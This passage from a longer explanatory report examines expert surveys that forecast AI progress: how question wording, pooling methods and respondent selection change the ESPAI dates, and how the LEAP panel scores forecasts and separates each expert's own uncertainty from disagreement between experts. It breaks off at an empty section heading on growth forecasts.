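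Forecast dates for practical tasks moved only a little between 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared between the two surveys. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average date moved one year earlier. Because more than a year had passed between rounds, the expected wait shrank by about two years. The forecasts look less accurate, or at least less consistent, over a longer period, since 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues traced back to 2016 had moved to a later date.

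Some of the tasks may also have been feasible before anyone answered the survey. To make the rounds comparable, the organisers kept every task from the earlier list, even if they thought AI had already done it. The list included transcribing speech and writing a good high school history essay. A respondent who thought such a task was a few years away may have been applying a higher standard than one who thought AI could already do it.

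The latest round took place in December 2024, but its results came out in 2026, so they reflect what researchers thought nearly two years before publication. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 researchers took part. The median estimate was that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054, a few years later than the 2023 figure. OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026.

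### Four years or twenty-four

Human-level AI is a much higher standard than usefulness, but more people answered questions about it, in more versions, than answered any question about a single task. The questions about human-level AI are therefore the best evidence of how the way a question is asked affects the answer.

Grace and colleagues say that high-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that no major disruption interrupts scientific work. This is the pooled forecast of the 1,714 people who answered in 2023, with the 20% and 80% dates from Adamczewski's tables:

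| Chance that machines can do every task | Date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 4 years |
| 20% | 2031 | 8 years |
| 50% | 2047 | 24 years |
| 80% | 2110 | 87 years |

A journalist could use the same curve to report truthfully either that AI researchers see a real chance of such machines within four years or that they do not expect a 50% chance for more than two decades.

The raw answers show the same pattern, so the pooling did not create it. Among people asked to give the number of years, the median answer was 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50%, and 50 years for 90%. Their answers varied widely. For a 50% chance, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years.

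The respondents seem to have been only partly aware of this. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount", and only 10% said "a lot".

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The two framings ought to give the same result. Someone who believes there is a 50% chance of an AI milestone within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked how long it will take for the chance to reach 50%, and "50%" when asked for the probability within 20 years. Because the organisers assigned the framings at random, two large groups should agree on average, even if individuals make mistakes.

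Forecasts from people who supplied years reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence after 17 years, compared with 34 years for people who supplied probabilities. The raw answers, which involve no curve-fitting, also show a twofold difference at both the 10% and 50% levels. In the first group, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. In the second group, they were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40.

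The effect also appears in answers to practical questions. When asked for the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. Among respondents asked instead for the year when that chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. A gap in the same direction appeared in all three rounds for which Grace and colleagues report results.

They do not explain it, but the form of the questions suggests a reason. Someone asked for the year in which the chance reaches 90% has to assume that the event will almost certainly happen, while someone asked for the probability within the next ten years can answer 0%, as many did. The dates in the question may also influence the answers. If the nearest date is ten years away, ten years can seem like the early end of the reasonable range.

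Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The published lead time of 24 years is therefore a compromise between groups that arrived at 17 and 34 years. The gap between those groups is larger than the 13-year drop in the headline date, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The drop is still meaningful because the organisers used the same mixture of framings in both years, which makes ESPAI better at detecting changes in opinion than at establishing what opinion is at a given time. Even the later of the two framings in 2023 gave a shorter lead time (34 years) than the combined forecast in 2022 (37 years).

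### All tasks and all occupations

A change from "tasks" to "occupations" makes a much bigger difference. Instead of the question about every task, 774 randomly chosen respondents in 2023 answered one about the "full automation of labor". This would be achieved when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Again the instructions said to think about feasibility, not adoption. These are the dates by which the pooled forecasts reached 50%:

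| Round | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecasts put the date when machines can do all tasks before the date when they can do all occupations. It should be the same or later, because an occupation is made up of tasks, or is itself one large and complicated task, so a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation. In the raw answers, the median respondent asked about tasks gave a 30% chance that machines could do all of them within twenty years, while the median respondent asked about occupations gave a 2% chance.

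Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several explanations. A former AI Impacts employee discusses them at more length in a post on *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* and finds none completely satisfactory.

One possible explanation for the difference is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Respondents who feared a war or a collapse might therefore have given later dates for occupations. But this is probably not the main cause. The average probability of automation within twenty years was 34.7% for tasks and 12.3% for occupations. For disruption to explain the whole difference, respondents would have had to see at least a 65% chance of a disruption that prevented automation in that period. According to the post, most people probably didn't read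 the wording that closely either.

Respondents may also have forecast adoption when asked about occupations. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody has a job, and a quick reader could miss the instruction to ignore adoption. If so, part of the gap is the delay between machines being able to do a job and employers using them for it. That would be an odd forecast, though, because it implies that employers would keep hiring people for half a century or more to do work that machines could do better and for less money.

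Some respondents may have understood "task" more narrowly than the organisers intended. A task can sound like something mental and well specified, such as translating a page, while a job includes physical work, vague responsibilities and dealing with whatever comes up. According to the post, the explanation probably has something to do with what people imagine a task to be.

The preceding questions may have reinforced that impression. Respondents asked about "every task" had typically first dated four items from the list of 39, most of which were only a few years away. Those asked about "all occupations" had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. The most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics, the respondents' own line of work. Someone who has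 just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. Researchers could test this explanation with data that AI Impacts has already published. If the examples matter, respondents who happened to receive easy tasks should give earlier dates for "every task" than those who received hard ones.

Few respondents can have had a settled date in mind before they took the survey. It takes about 15 minutes, and only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Most of them probably worked out an answer on the spot, from whatever the question brought to mind. The pooled date for solving a Millennium Prize problem was 2050, three years after the date by which machines were supposed to be able to do everything. A group with a firm shared picture of the future would be unlikely to produce that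 pair of dates, although no individual need have contradicted themselves, since few people answered both questions and such problems may be beyond human ability too.

As a third approach, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, rather than asking for a date. If someone has seen a quarter of the distance covered in five years, the remaining three quarters will take another fifteen at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the question about tasks and far from the 93 years from the question about occupations. This is some reason to trust the earlier date more, though the calculation assumes a constant pace, and 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

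The same experts may give very different dates when asked "When will AI do an accountant's tasks?" and "When will AI do an accountant's job?" Answers to the occupation question are also less stable. The forecast date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023.

### How much the analysis moves the date

Between the raw answers and the headline there are several decisions that respondents never see, and Adamczewski tested how much each of them matters.

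The pooled forecast barely changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that match all three answers exactly, tried other standard families, or measured the error differently. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot pass through three arbitrary points, and some of the original fits were bad. One respondent saw a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave that date 99.98%. But most of the fits were acceptable, and the bad ones had little effect on the average.

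These checks do not test the assumption that the event will eventually happen. All such curves rise to 100%, so they produce a date even for a respondent who thinks the event may never happen. Nobody in the fixed-years group answered a question about any year after 2073, so for half of the respondents, the 2116 date for all occupations is an extrapolation decades beyond their answers. When Adamczewski extended the pooled curve for occupations to the 80% point, it reached 2843, a date that should not be read as any respondent's opinion.

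The method of combining forecasts has a larger effect. Averaging the years directly doesn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines doing every task, respondents gave a mean answer of 1,310 and a median of 20. Grace and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging the probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median probability. Suppose three people give chances of 5%, 10% and 90% for an early date. The mean is 35% and the median is 10%. If they give 30%, 95% and 99% for a much later date, the mean is about 75% and the median is 95%. The median is therefore lower for early dates and higher for late ones, which makes the curve steeper and implies more certainty about the timing. Adamczewski considers the switch to medians important but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

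A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging the probabilities, which gives extreme answers more influence. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%, while this method gives 3.2%. If the first forecast is 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the third method's result falls to 1.0%. Statisticians have good arguments for this method, but it fails here because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and one such answer overrides everyone else's.

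The decision with the greatest effect on the median year has little to do with statistics. Adamczewski regards tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question, and therefore puts the answers together with equal weight:

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, gamma curves, mean probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, gamma curves, mean probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
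| Tasks and occupations together, flexible curves, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The published median for occupations is 2116; Adamczewski recalculated it with the original method and got 2110. The combined analysis moves the headline forecast from 2047 to 2073. Nearly all of that shift comes from including the occupations, since the new curves and averaging barely change the median year for each question.

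It is debatable whether 2073 is a better summary. If people understood "occupations" as a question about adoption, the combined figure mixes two different events and is not a forecast of either. Adamczewski defends it partly on the practical grounds that readers remember one number, and that if researchers publish two, others will choose between them. Of seven academic articles that cited the 2023 results and gave a date for human-level AI, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. Most readers will therefore have seen the early date without learning that a slightly different question produced one about seventy years later.

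Adamczewski is more confident that reports should show how much the experts differ. In the combined analysis, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. For occupations in 2080 and 2100, the answers clustered near zero and near certainty, so a pooled chance of 50% would match almost nobody's view. The charts in the original paper include a narrow band around the average, which a casual reader could mistake for agreement. The band is a confidence interval, which shows how precisely a sample of this size estimates the average opinion. It narrows as more people take part, however much they disagree. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the entire chart.

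### Who answers, and whether they can forecast

Critics have objected that only 15% of the people invited responded, and that those who did may be unrepresentative. AI Impacts replies that 15% is normal or better for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but its results predict a rate of about 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited. A comparable survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%. Few people quit after seeing the questions. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

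The response rate was respectable, but the organisers also checked for bias by looking up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than the others. A representative sample would therefore have given a somewhat earlier date. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the people invited.

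People who worry about AI's dangers may have been more eager to take part. AI Impacts accepts that this is probably true of AI safety researchers, but argues that there are too few of them to matter much. As a check, the organisers looked only at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and found the same median estimate of the risk of human extinction or something similarly severe. This is a good check for the risk question, but it does not show that the forecast dates would also stay the same.

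Sarma and colleagues suspect that such surveys lean towards optimism. Payments and reminders cannot correct such a bias, because sceptics who never went into AI research are not sent the survey.

The other main objection is that knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at predicting it. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper, describing their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. The wording experiments support that caution, since a practised forecaster should notice that a 50% chance and a 30% chance within 20 years are different forecasts.

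AI Impacts gives two reasons for surveying researchers despite doubts about their forecasts. First, knowing what researchers believe is useful even if they are wrong, because it can refute claims that nobody in the field expects a given outcome. Second, a government deciding whether to regulate a technology or speed it up already relies on some guess about the future. Without a trustworthy model, the stated guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. AI Impacts does not claim that the forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates that need closer study rather than as exact numbers to act on.

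## A monthly panel that records each expert's uncertainty

ESPAI's pooled dates combine disagreement between researchers with each researcher's own uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, publishes the two separately for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It has surveyed this panel roughly once a month since June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years. Most of its questions ask how much of something there will be by a given year, so the answers are amounts rather than dates like ESPAI's.

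### The panel and its rules

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel and its first three surveys. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one survey, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on AI policy, many of them at think tanks. The institute sought people a government would be likely to consult. More than half of the computer scientists and nearly four fifths of the economists were professors, and 20 of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions.

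The institute's lists held about 4,000 people in the four fields, and 280 of them, or 7%, joined the panel, compared with 15% for ESPAI in 2023. From the industry list, 57 of 1,640 joined. The panel also differed from the invited group. About 28% of its members had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good and in which many people worry about AI's dangers, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked for a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues therefore weight the answers so that each field counts for a quarter and the panel resembles the invited group in age, experience and these affiliations. The weighting hardly changed the results, which suggests that differences in the measured traits mattered little, but it cannot correct for traits they did not measure, such as a taste for forecasting.

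Experts who complete every survey earn $2,000 a year, and superforecasters who do so earn $1,000. Members of the public earn $8 per survey. Participants can also win prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons. Each survey has five or six questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on them and the median superforecaster spent 90, compared with about 15 minutes for ESPAI.

Every question comes with background data and resolution criteria. In the question about driverless ride-hailing, for example, a trip counts only if the car needs no human intervention while it drives itself, though the car may be limited to certain areas or conditions. The institute will take the figures from the companies' financial reports or, if these are missing, consult at least three outside specialists. Even so, participants interpreted a question about AI tutoring in schools so differently that the institute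 dropped it.

For a quantity, each participant gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, and the scoring rule rewards honest ones. Suppose someone enters q as their percentile τ (0.25 for the 25th) and the outcome turns out to be y. The penalty is

τ × (y − q) if y is at or above q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

If an expert enters 9% as the 25th percentile (q = 9%, τ = 0.25), the penalty is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points for an outcome of 19% and 0.75 × 4 = 3 points for an outcome of 5%. Each percentage point added to q raises the penalty by 1 − τ when the outcome is below q and lowers it by τ when the outcome is above q. The expected penalty is therefore lowest when the chance of an outcome below q is τ, which is the definition of the percentile. For events that either happen or don't, the institute uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome,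 counted as 1 or 0. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not.

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that if the largest prizes go to the top scorers, participants can gain by making forecasts bolder than their actual beliefs. A prize is also a rather weak incentive when the answer won't be known until 2040.

### Work hours, driverless rides and new drugs

Three of LEAP's questions come close to asking when AI will be useful. They measure integration, which is imperfect evidence of usefulness because organisations sometimes adopt tools that don't save anyone time.

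One question asks what share of all US work hours generative AI will assist, as estimated from workers' own reports in a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis or a similar one. Another asks what share of US ride-hailing trips will have no driver. The question about drugs concerns those that US regulators approved in the year before, and asks what share of their sales will come from drugs whose discovery depended on AI methods that did not exist before 2022. These are the experts' answers:

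| Question | Median forecast | Middle half of experts' medians | Median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles | Pooled 50% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 9–30% | 9% and 28% | 7–35% |
| Driverless share of ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 20% | 10–40% | 8% and 35% | 7–46% |
| Share of new drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 10–50% | 10% and 43% | 8–54% |

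The middle half of the medians shows how much the experts disagree. For drugs, a quarter of them expect AI discoveries to bring in no more than a tenth of the revenue in 2040, and another quarter expect at least half. The percentiles in the next column show how unsure the experts are. For work hours, half of them put their 25th percentile at 9% or below, and half put their 75th at 28% or above. The ranges in the two columns look similar.

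Even the cautious end of these forecasts implies substantial growth. The median expert sees a 75% chance that generative AI will assist at least 9% of work hours in 2030, compared with a best estimate of about 4% for November 2024. But the institute showed participants 2% instead, from an earlier version of the St. Louis study, which later gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. Experts who had seen the 4% estimate might well have forecast more than 18%.

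AI assistance also does not necessarily save time. An hour that a worker spends mostly correcting an AI draft would count towards the 18%, although the tool would not be useful to them in the strict sense.

### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

Murphy and colleagues turn each expert's three percentiles into a full curve before combining them. They fit a beta distribution, which can take many shapes, to quantities with a minimum and a maximum, such as percentages. They fit a gamma distribution to quantities with only one limit, such as investment, as Grace and colleagues did for dates. The pooled distribution is the weighted average of all the curves.

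They then measure its width by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation. If forecaster i has a curve with mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ, and the answers have weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the variance of the pooled distribution is

V = Σ wᵢvᵢ + Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − m̄)²

where m̄ is the weighted average of the means. The first sum is the average of the individual variances, which is the within-forecaster uncertainty. The second is the variance of the individual means, which is the between-forecaster disagreement. Nothing is left over, so each can be stated as a share of the total.

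For work hours in 2030, the pooled standard deviation is 22 percentage points, so the variance is 22² = 484. The experts' own uncertainty makes up 53% of that, or about 257, and disagreement between them makes up the other 227 or so. Taking square roots gives a standard deviation of roughly 16 points for an expert's own curve and roughly 15 for the spread of the experts' means around their average.

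Across all the questions on which participants gave percentiles, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance to each expert's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. Different definitions of usefulness cannot explain most of that disagreement, since everyone was given the same criteria. An individual expert's curve has on average only about 70% of the pooled standard deviation (the square root of 0.49), so even a candid expert's range is too narrow to represent the panel.

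Disagreement's share of the variance rose for work hours, from 35% for the end of 2025 to 47% for 2030, but fell for drug discovery, from 59% for 2027 to 52% for 2040. Experts do not seem to disagree consistently more, relative to their own uncertainty, about the distant future.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Half of each person's probability lies outside the two outer percentiles they gave, and the variance depends heavily on how the fitted curve distributes that half. Murphy and colleagues also note that a pool of well-calibrated forecasts is not well calibrated, so the pooled range describes the panel's opinions better than it predicts the outcome.

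### Three to five years and twenty years, pooled

The same arithmetic works for dates. In an invented example, expert A has a 50% range of 3 to 5 years for some use of AI, and expert B has one of 12 to 33 years. The example replaces LEAP's beta and gamma curves with lognormal curves, in which the logarithm of the number of years follows a bell curve. This suits lead times because, on a logarithmic scale, going from 4 years to 8 is as big a step as going from 20 to 40.

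The mean of each bell curve lies halfway between the logarithms of the two percentiles. A's mean is (ln 3 + ln 5) / 2 = 1.35, which corresponds to a median of 3.9 years. The middle half of a bell curve is 1.349 standard deviations wide, so A's standard deviation is (ln 5 − ln 3) / 1.349 = 0.38.

| | 50% range | Median | Mean of the logarithm | Variance of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 3–5 years | 3.9 years | 1.35 | 0.14 |
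| Expert B | 12–33 years | 19.9 years | 2.99 | 0.56 |

With equal weights, the average of the variances is 0.35. The two means are each 0.82 from their midpoint, so the variance of the means is 0.82², or 0.67. Disagreement therefore makes up about two thirds of the total variance of 1.02.

Three ways of combining these two forecasts give three different numbers. The pooled median, the point at which the average of the two curves reaches 50%, is about 7 years. The geometric mean of the two medians (the square root of 3.9 × 19.9) is about 9 years, and their plain average is about 12. Counting from the end of 2026, the same two forecasts give a date between 2033 and 2038, depending on the method.

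Both experts would also find the pooled median implausible as a midpoint. A gives a 93% chance that the event will have happened by then, and B gives 7%. The pooled 50% range, from about 4 years to about 20, is much more informative because it contains both experts' medians.

Disagreement makes up two thirds of the variance in this example on a logarithmic scale, but only about a third in ordinary years, because B's 10% chance of more than 52 years adds so much variance. LEAP's published shares use the ordinary scale, mostly for percentages, so its 51% is not directly comparable with the two thirds here.

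### Who expects more and who expects less

LEAP offers hardly any evidence that experts disagree because they come from different fields, with AI developers expecting a lot from AI and economists expecting little. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of the four specialisms on every forecast where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more or less AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

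Each group has around 70 to 120 people, so the panel could easily miss a moderate difference between groups, and few of its members work at the leading labs. Still, an expert's field matters surprisingly little when people answer the same question. Economists and AI researchers may seem to disagree more in public because they are usually forecasting different events.

Superforecasters were also close to the experts. In 69% of the forecasts the two groups were statistically indistinguishable, in 26% the superforecasters expected less progress, and in 4% they expected more. But some of the gaps were large. For driverless rides in 2030, the median superforecaster said 8%, compared with the experts' 20%. For AI-discovered drugs in 2040, superforecasters gave the higher figure, 45% compared with the experts' 25%.

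People who give similar forecasts can also have different expectations. In the fourth survey, from November and December 2025, the two groups gave nearly the same forecasts for the growth of data centres. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some participants attributed the building boom and the high valuations of AI companies to a bubble. Others thought that AI agents would greatly increase companies' revenue without adding to their workforces. These participants presumably disagree about what will happen after the boom.

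The public generally expected less progress than the experts did. Its answers implied significantly less progress in 71% of the forecasts and significantly more in 21%. The median member of the public expected generative AI to assist 10% of work hours in 2030 and 12% of rides to be driverless. However, the two groups' forecasts overlap substantially. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert would have a more ambitious forecast than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time.

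Carelessness does not seem to explain the public's lower forecasts. The institute had accuracy scores for 832 of the public participants from an earlier project. When Murphy and colleagues split them into a more accurate and a less accurate half, neither half consistently expected more from AI. Members of the public seemed surer of their forecasts than the experts were. Uncertainty made up 37% of the variance in the public's forecasts and 49% in the experts', so a larger share of the public's spread came from disagreement.

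### The reasons behind high and low forecasts

Participants explain their forecasts in writing, and wrote 1.7 million words in the first three surveys. On driverless rides, experts with high forecasts argued that the technology already worked and that Waymo, then the only company offering such rides in the US, was more than doubling in size every year. They also argued that more rides yield more data, which should make the cars safer. Experts with low forecasts pointed to a long history of broken promises and argued that the cars need so much local adjustment, even for single intersections, that their success in Phoenix is a poor guide to how they will do in Boston.

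These positions are closer than the forecasts suggest. The driverless share was about 0.27% at the end of 2024. To reach the experts' 20% by the end of 2030, it would have to double about every eleven and a half months. To reach the superforecasters' 8%, it would have to double about every fifteen months. A modest disagreement about the growth rate therefore produces a large gap between the forecasts for 2030. A few more years of ride counts should show which rate is more accurate.

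Optimists about new drugs cited faster design and testing, and the high success rate of AI-discovered drugs in phase I trials, the first tests in people. Sceptics replied that early AI-discovered drugs had done no better than others in phase II, and that AI would not speed up regulatory approval. One expert put the median time to get a drug through approval at more than ten years. Experts' knowledge of such delays may explain why they expected less than the public in the short run but more in the long run. They forecast that AI-discovered drugs would account for 1.6% of new drug sales in 2027 and 25% in 2040, while the public forecast 2.5% and 15%.

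Opinions about AI progress in general divided along similar lines. People who expected fast progress extrapolated from the steady gains that larger models had brought, and some thought AI would soon help to improve AI. People who expected slow progress doubted that there would be enough good training data or electricity, or believed that language models would have to be replaced by a different kind of system. Some drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. One expert thought the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five years, while another thought the progress in that period had been immense.

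The argument most relevant to usefulness came from an expert who expected bottlenecks. When one part of an economy speeds up, delays in the slower parts do more economic damage, just as a blocked Suez Canal does more damage when there is more shipping. There may be thousands of such obstacles, and many will become visible only after AI speeds up the work around them. This would explain how a capable tool could disappoint for years. It also makes a precise date hard to defend, because nobody can estimate how long an obstacle will last before knowing what it is.

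Experts can interpret a question differently even when its criteria are detailed. LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Experts with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful acceleration of joint work by people and AI, while those with low forecasts applied a stricter standard. Many of the experts with low forecasts also pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, so they considered the early dates almost impossible however good the mathematics was. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, and OpenAI's solution came more than a year before that date.

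### The "rapid progress" question

The most quoted figure from LEAP's first survey came from a different question than the one in the headline. Participants read three descriptions of what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs of up to five days. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform it, and it can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and shorten years of research to months or less.

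Experts estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. Their average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance that the world would be closest to that scenario, and used it as evidence that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do.

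A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the discrepancy. In December 2025 the blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how much it could matter. Consider someone who believes that there is a 23% chance of rapid progress:

- If asked how likely rapid progress is, they should say 23%.
- If asked how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, they have to allow for the panel's mistakes. Suppose they think the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really were rapid, and 20% of the time if it were not. They should then say 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.
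- If asked what share of the panel will choose "rapid", they have to average over both futures. Suppose they expect 86% of members to choose it if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. Under LEAP's scoring rule for single estimates, which penalises the square of the error, their best answer is 35%. Under a rule that penalised only the size of the error, it would be 20%, the share in the likelier future.

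The same belief therefore leads to four different answers, and LEAP had asked for the share. A comment under the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, compares this to an election, where a candidate predicted to win 55% of the vote does not have a 55% chance of winning.

Probably few participants did this calculation. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. So the answers probably mix probabilities with predicted shares, and nobody can now separate the two.

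The institute corrected the paper and the announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so a plain probability could never be scored, whereas the institute can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, added that asking panellists about their colleagues separates a stubborn member's own view from what the group will conclude. He also said that the paper's main findings rest on several pieces of evidence.

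titotal accepts that the error does not undermine the rest of the study, but replies that one number cannot do both jobs. Someone who answers 50% may think that rapid progress is an even bet, or may think that the panel will answer at random whatever happens. titotal would ask for the plain probability without scoring it, and then for a prediction about the panel that can be scored. This seems the better design, since the institute already included some unscored questions in the same survey.

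Bouchard also objected to the slow scenario, in which household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. On Metaculus, the median forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, later than the scenario's date. A participant who expected AI to stall would have had to pick "slow", the nearest of the three scenarios. The 28% that the average expert gave this scenario therefore covers anything from stagnation to considerable progress, although the first version of the paper described it as the chance of a plateau near current levels.

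LEAP's forecasts of work hours, driverless rides and drug sales avoid this problem because they refer to quantities outside the panel. The short summaries of its surveys are more open to criticism. After the fifth survey asked when AI would beat superforecasters, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the institute's blog post lacked the nuance of its full report.

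### What changed by the summer of 2026

The institute repeats some questions to see whether people change their minds. It first did this in Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, using a scale by the writer Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade", electricity is at level 8, and agriculture is at level 9. Participants assigned probabilities to the levels that AI might reach by 2040.

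The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times. In nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Some individuals moved much further, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one, so much of the movement cancelled out in the average.

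The same wave included a question about AI's ability to work unaided. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. An employer could delegate a lot to such a model, but someone would still have to check its work because it would fail about one task in five.

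The experts' date looks late given the measurements available at the time. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Less than one and a half doublings would bring that to eight hours. The superforecasters, who had expected slightly less progress than experts in 2025, now gave an earlier date than the experts did.

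They also did so for artificial general intelligence, with a median of 2047 against the experts' 2050. The institute defined this strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked for the probability that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The answer is therefore a probability, although it depends on the panel's judgement.

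The experts' date of 2050 applies only if human-level AI arrives by 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On the same condition, the 25th and 75th percentiles were 2039 and 2065. Someone with exactly these views would put the chance of human-level AI at only 40% by 2050 (80% of 50%) and at 50% by about 2057. A report that says experts think human-level AI is more likely than not by 2050 omits the condition and so gives a date about seven years too early.

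Wave 9 asked about catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy, which the Forecasting Research Institute covers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In Wave 10, in June and July 2026, participants predicted how much money the average American chatbot user would want in return for giving up AI for a month. This question comes closer to measuring usefulness than most. The amount reflects the trouble of checking a chatbot's answers, because people who spend their time correcting its mistakes would not ask much to give it up. But it covers private use as well as work.

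In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both predicted that users in 2026 would require an average of about $450 a month, or $5,400 a year, to give up AI. They expect this average to reach about $1,500 a month in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. Experiments in 2019, with somewhat different methods, valued digital maps at $3,648 a year, email at $8,414 and search engines at $17,530. Some participants expected a growing minority of heavy users to demand enormous sums, while others thought that newer, lighter users would pull the average down. Since a few very high answers can greatly raise an average, the typical user might give up AI for far less than $450 a month.

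## What economists, executives and workers expect

Economists usually look for AI's usefulness in gross domestic product (GDP) and productivity, although it shows up there last. GDP values what an economy produces at the prices people pay, so it misses much of the worth of a free or cheap tool. For example, a person's free use of a chatbot adds nothing to GDP, even if they would want $450 a month to give up AI.

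### Growth forecasts from five groups

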